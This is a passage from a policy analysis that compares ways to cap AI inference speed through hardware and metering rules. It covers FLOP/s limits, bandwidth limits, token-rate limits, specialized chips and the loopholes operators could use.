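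These chips used to be a niche product, but the largest AI companies now want them. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's inference technology for a reported $20 billion, and Groq's founder and core engineers joined Nvidia. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity from Cerebras through 2028, in a deal worth over $10 billion.

Cost may still limit how widely operators use SRAM designs. Davies and colleagues calculate that these are nearly ten times less cost-effective than DRAM designs when users accept moderate speeds. But a speed limit is meant to stop operators who want even one very fast agent, and they might pay the extra cost.

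### Chips for prefill and chips for decode

Manufacturers have begun to design chips for either prefill or decode. A rule that sets one limit for every chip assumes that each chip handles both phases, which is becoming less true. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a system that pairs GPUs for prefill with other GPUs for decode. According to Patel and Singh, Google's eighth generation of TPUs reportedly comes as separate chips for training and inference.

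Other companies are changing the memory. Qualcomm's AI200 has 768 GB of a cheaper, slower kind of DRAM on each card, which makes it better suited to holding large models than to running models fast. Qualcomm claims that the AI200's successor, due in 2027, will have more than ten times the effective bandwidth because the chip does some of its computing next to the memory. A rule that counts only the traffic between memory and processor might miss much of that gain.

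A rule that covers only chips exceeding both an arithmetic threshold and a bandwidth threshold could miss specialized chips. A decode chip with fast memory and weak arithmetic would stay below the arithmetic threshold, and a prefill chip would stay below the bandwidth threshold. An operator could buy both and connect them. Nvidia used this kind of gap in the 2022 export rule when it sold the A800 and H800. To cover specialized chips, a rule would have to apply to any chip that exceeds either threshold.

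### Four possible rules

The table compares limits on arithmetic, bandwidth, or both with a limit on tokens per second.

| Rule | What it slows | What it misses | Cost to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s alone | Prefill, training, decode in large batches | Decode for one user or small batches | Slows graphics and arithmetic-heavy simulations |
| Bandwidth alone | Decode, including single-stream speed | Most prefill and training; SRAM, if the rule counts only DRAM | Slows programs that do little arithmetic per byte |
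| FLOP/s and bandwidth | Both phases and training | Models split over many chips; SRAM, if the rule counts only DRAM | Slows nearly all demanding programs |
| Metered token rate | The output of each user or agent, on any chip | Models that people run on their own hardware; many accounts used together | Almost none outside language models |

A bandwidth limit would slow some work that has nothing to do with AI. Many scientific programs, such as those that use large matrices made up mostly of zeros, read a lot of data and do little arithmetic on it. Training would slow less than decode because it processes many tokens together, but reinforcement learning would still slow down because the model has to generate so many answers. Limiting both bandwidth and arithmetic throughput gives the broadest protection against fast inference, but it also burdens other users the most.

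A limit on the metered token rate would constrain the quantity that matters for an agent's speed. It would apply equally whether the provider used H100s, H20s or Groq chips, and whether or not it compressed the weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that major providers already limit requests, tokens or computation, so they would need to develop little that is new.

If a provider limits each agent to an average of 31 tokens per second by allowing 1,860 per minute, an agent could use them all in nine seconds at 205 tokens per second and then wait. To prevent such bursts, the provider would have to enforce the limit over intervals of a second or less. A user could also open many accounts and run agents in parallel, although each chain of reasoning would still be slow.

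Tokens aren't a fixed unit of thought either. A larger model can do more with each one, and a developer could design a vocabulary whose tokens stand for longer pieces of text. Looped models like those Ha and Kim studied do more computation per token, and a strict token limit would give developers a reason to build more of them.

A limit on inference rate is hardest to enforce against an operator who runs a model privately and doesn't want to comply. A chip processes matrices, and there is no simple way to determine from the chip how many tokens they represent, so the count has to come from software, which the operator controls. Ansari rates none of the 20 inference controls in the study as adequate against a capable state that runs its own models. Metering also raises privacy concerns, because someone has to track how people use AI. A hardware limit avoids this, but it applies equally to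 AI agents and weather forecasting.

### The case for limiting FLOP/s

A limit on arithmetic throughput slows token generation only when the share of throughput it leaves is smaller than 1 divided by the task's headroom. For Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, this threshold is about 17% of peak throughput for the largest batch that fits in memory, 11% for 64 users, 2.6% for 8 users and 0.36% for a single user.

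Few regulators would set a limit as low as 0.36%, because a 2,048-token prompt would then take almost 10 seconds to read. But a limit can be useful without slowing a single user's tokens. Companies that serve the public want large batches to keep costs down, so a limit of 5% would cut their output even though one privileged user could still get full speed. It would also restrict methods that improve a model's answers by running many attempts in parallel, because these depend on total throughput and each chip could run fewer attempts.

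A limit on arithmetic also slows training, which a bandwidth limit mostly does not affect. Patel and Singh estimate that training Llama-3-8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. At peak speed, 1,000 H100s would need 8.4 days. With 15% of their arithmetic throughput, they would need 56 days, and with 1%, 2.3 years. FLOP/s is therefore the better target for a policy meant to slow the development of new models.

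It also has practical advantages. Regulators already use TPP to classify chips, and Aguirre argues that total computation is an imperfect proxy for capability but that they can measure and verify it. Bandwidth is harder to define because a rule has to specify which kinds of memory count.

Any fixed cap weakens as software improves. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that pace, the same task would take almost 100 times less computation after five years. Bandwidth limits would weaken similarly, as the gains from 4-bit weights show.

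Older chips are a more immediate problem for an arithmetic limit. The limit would barely slow decode, so an operator could read prompts on chips made before it took effect and send the KV caches to new chips for decode. Servers that separate the two phases already transfer caches like this. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Until then, operators would still have a large stock of unrestricted chips.
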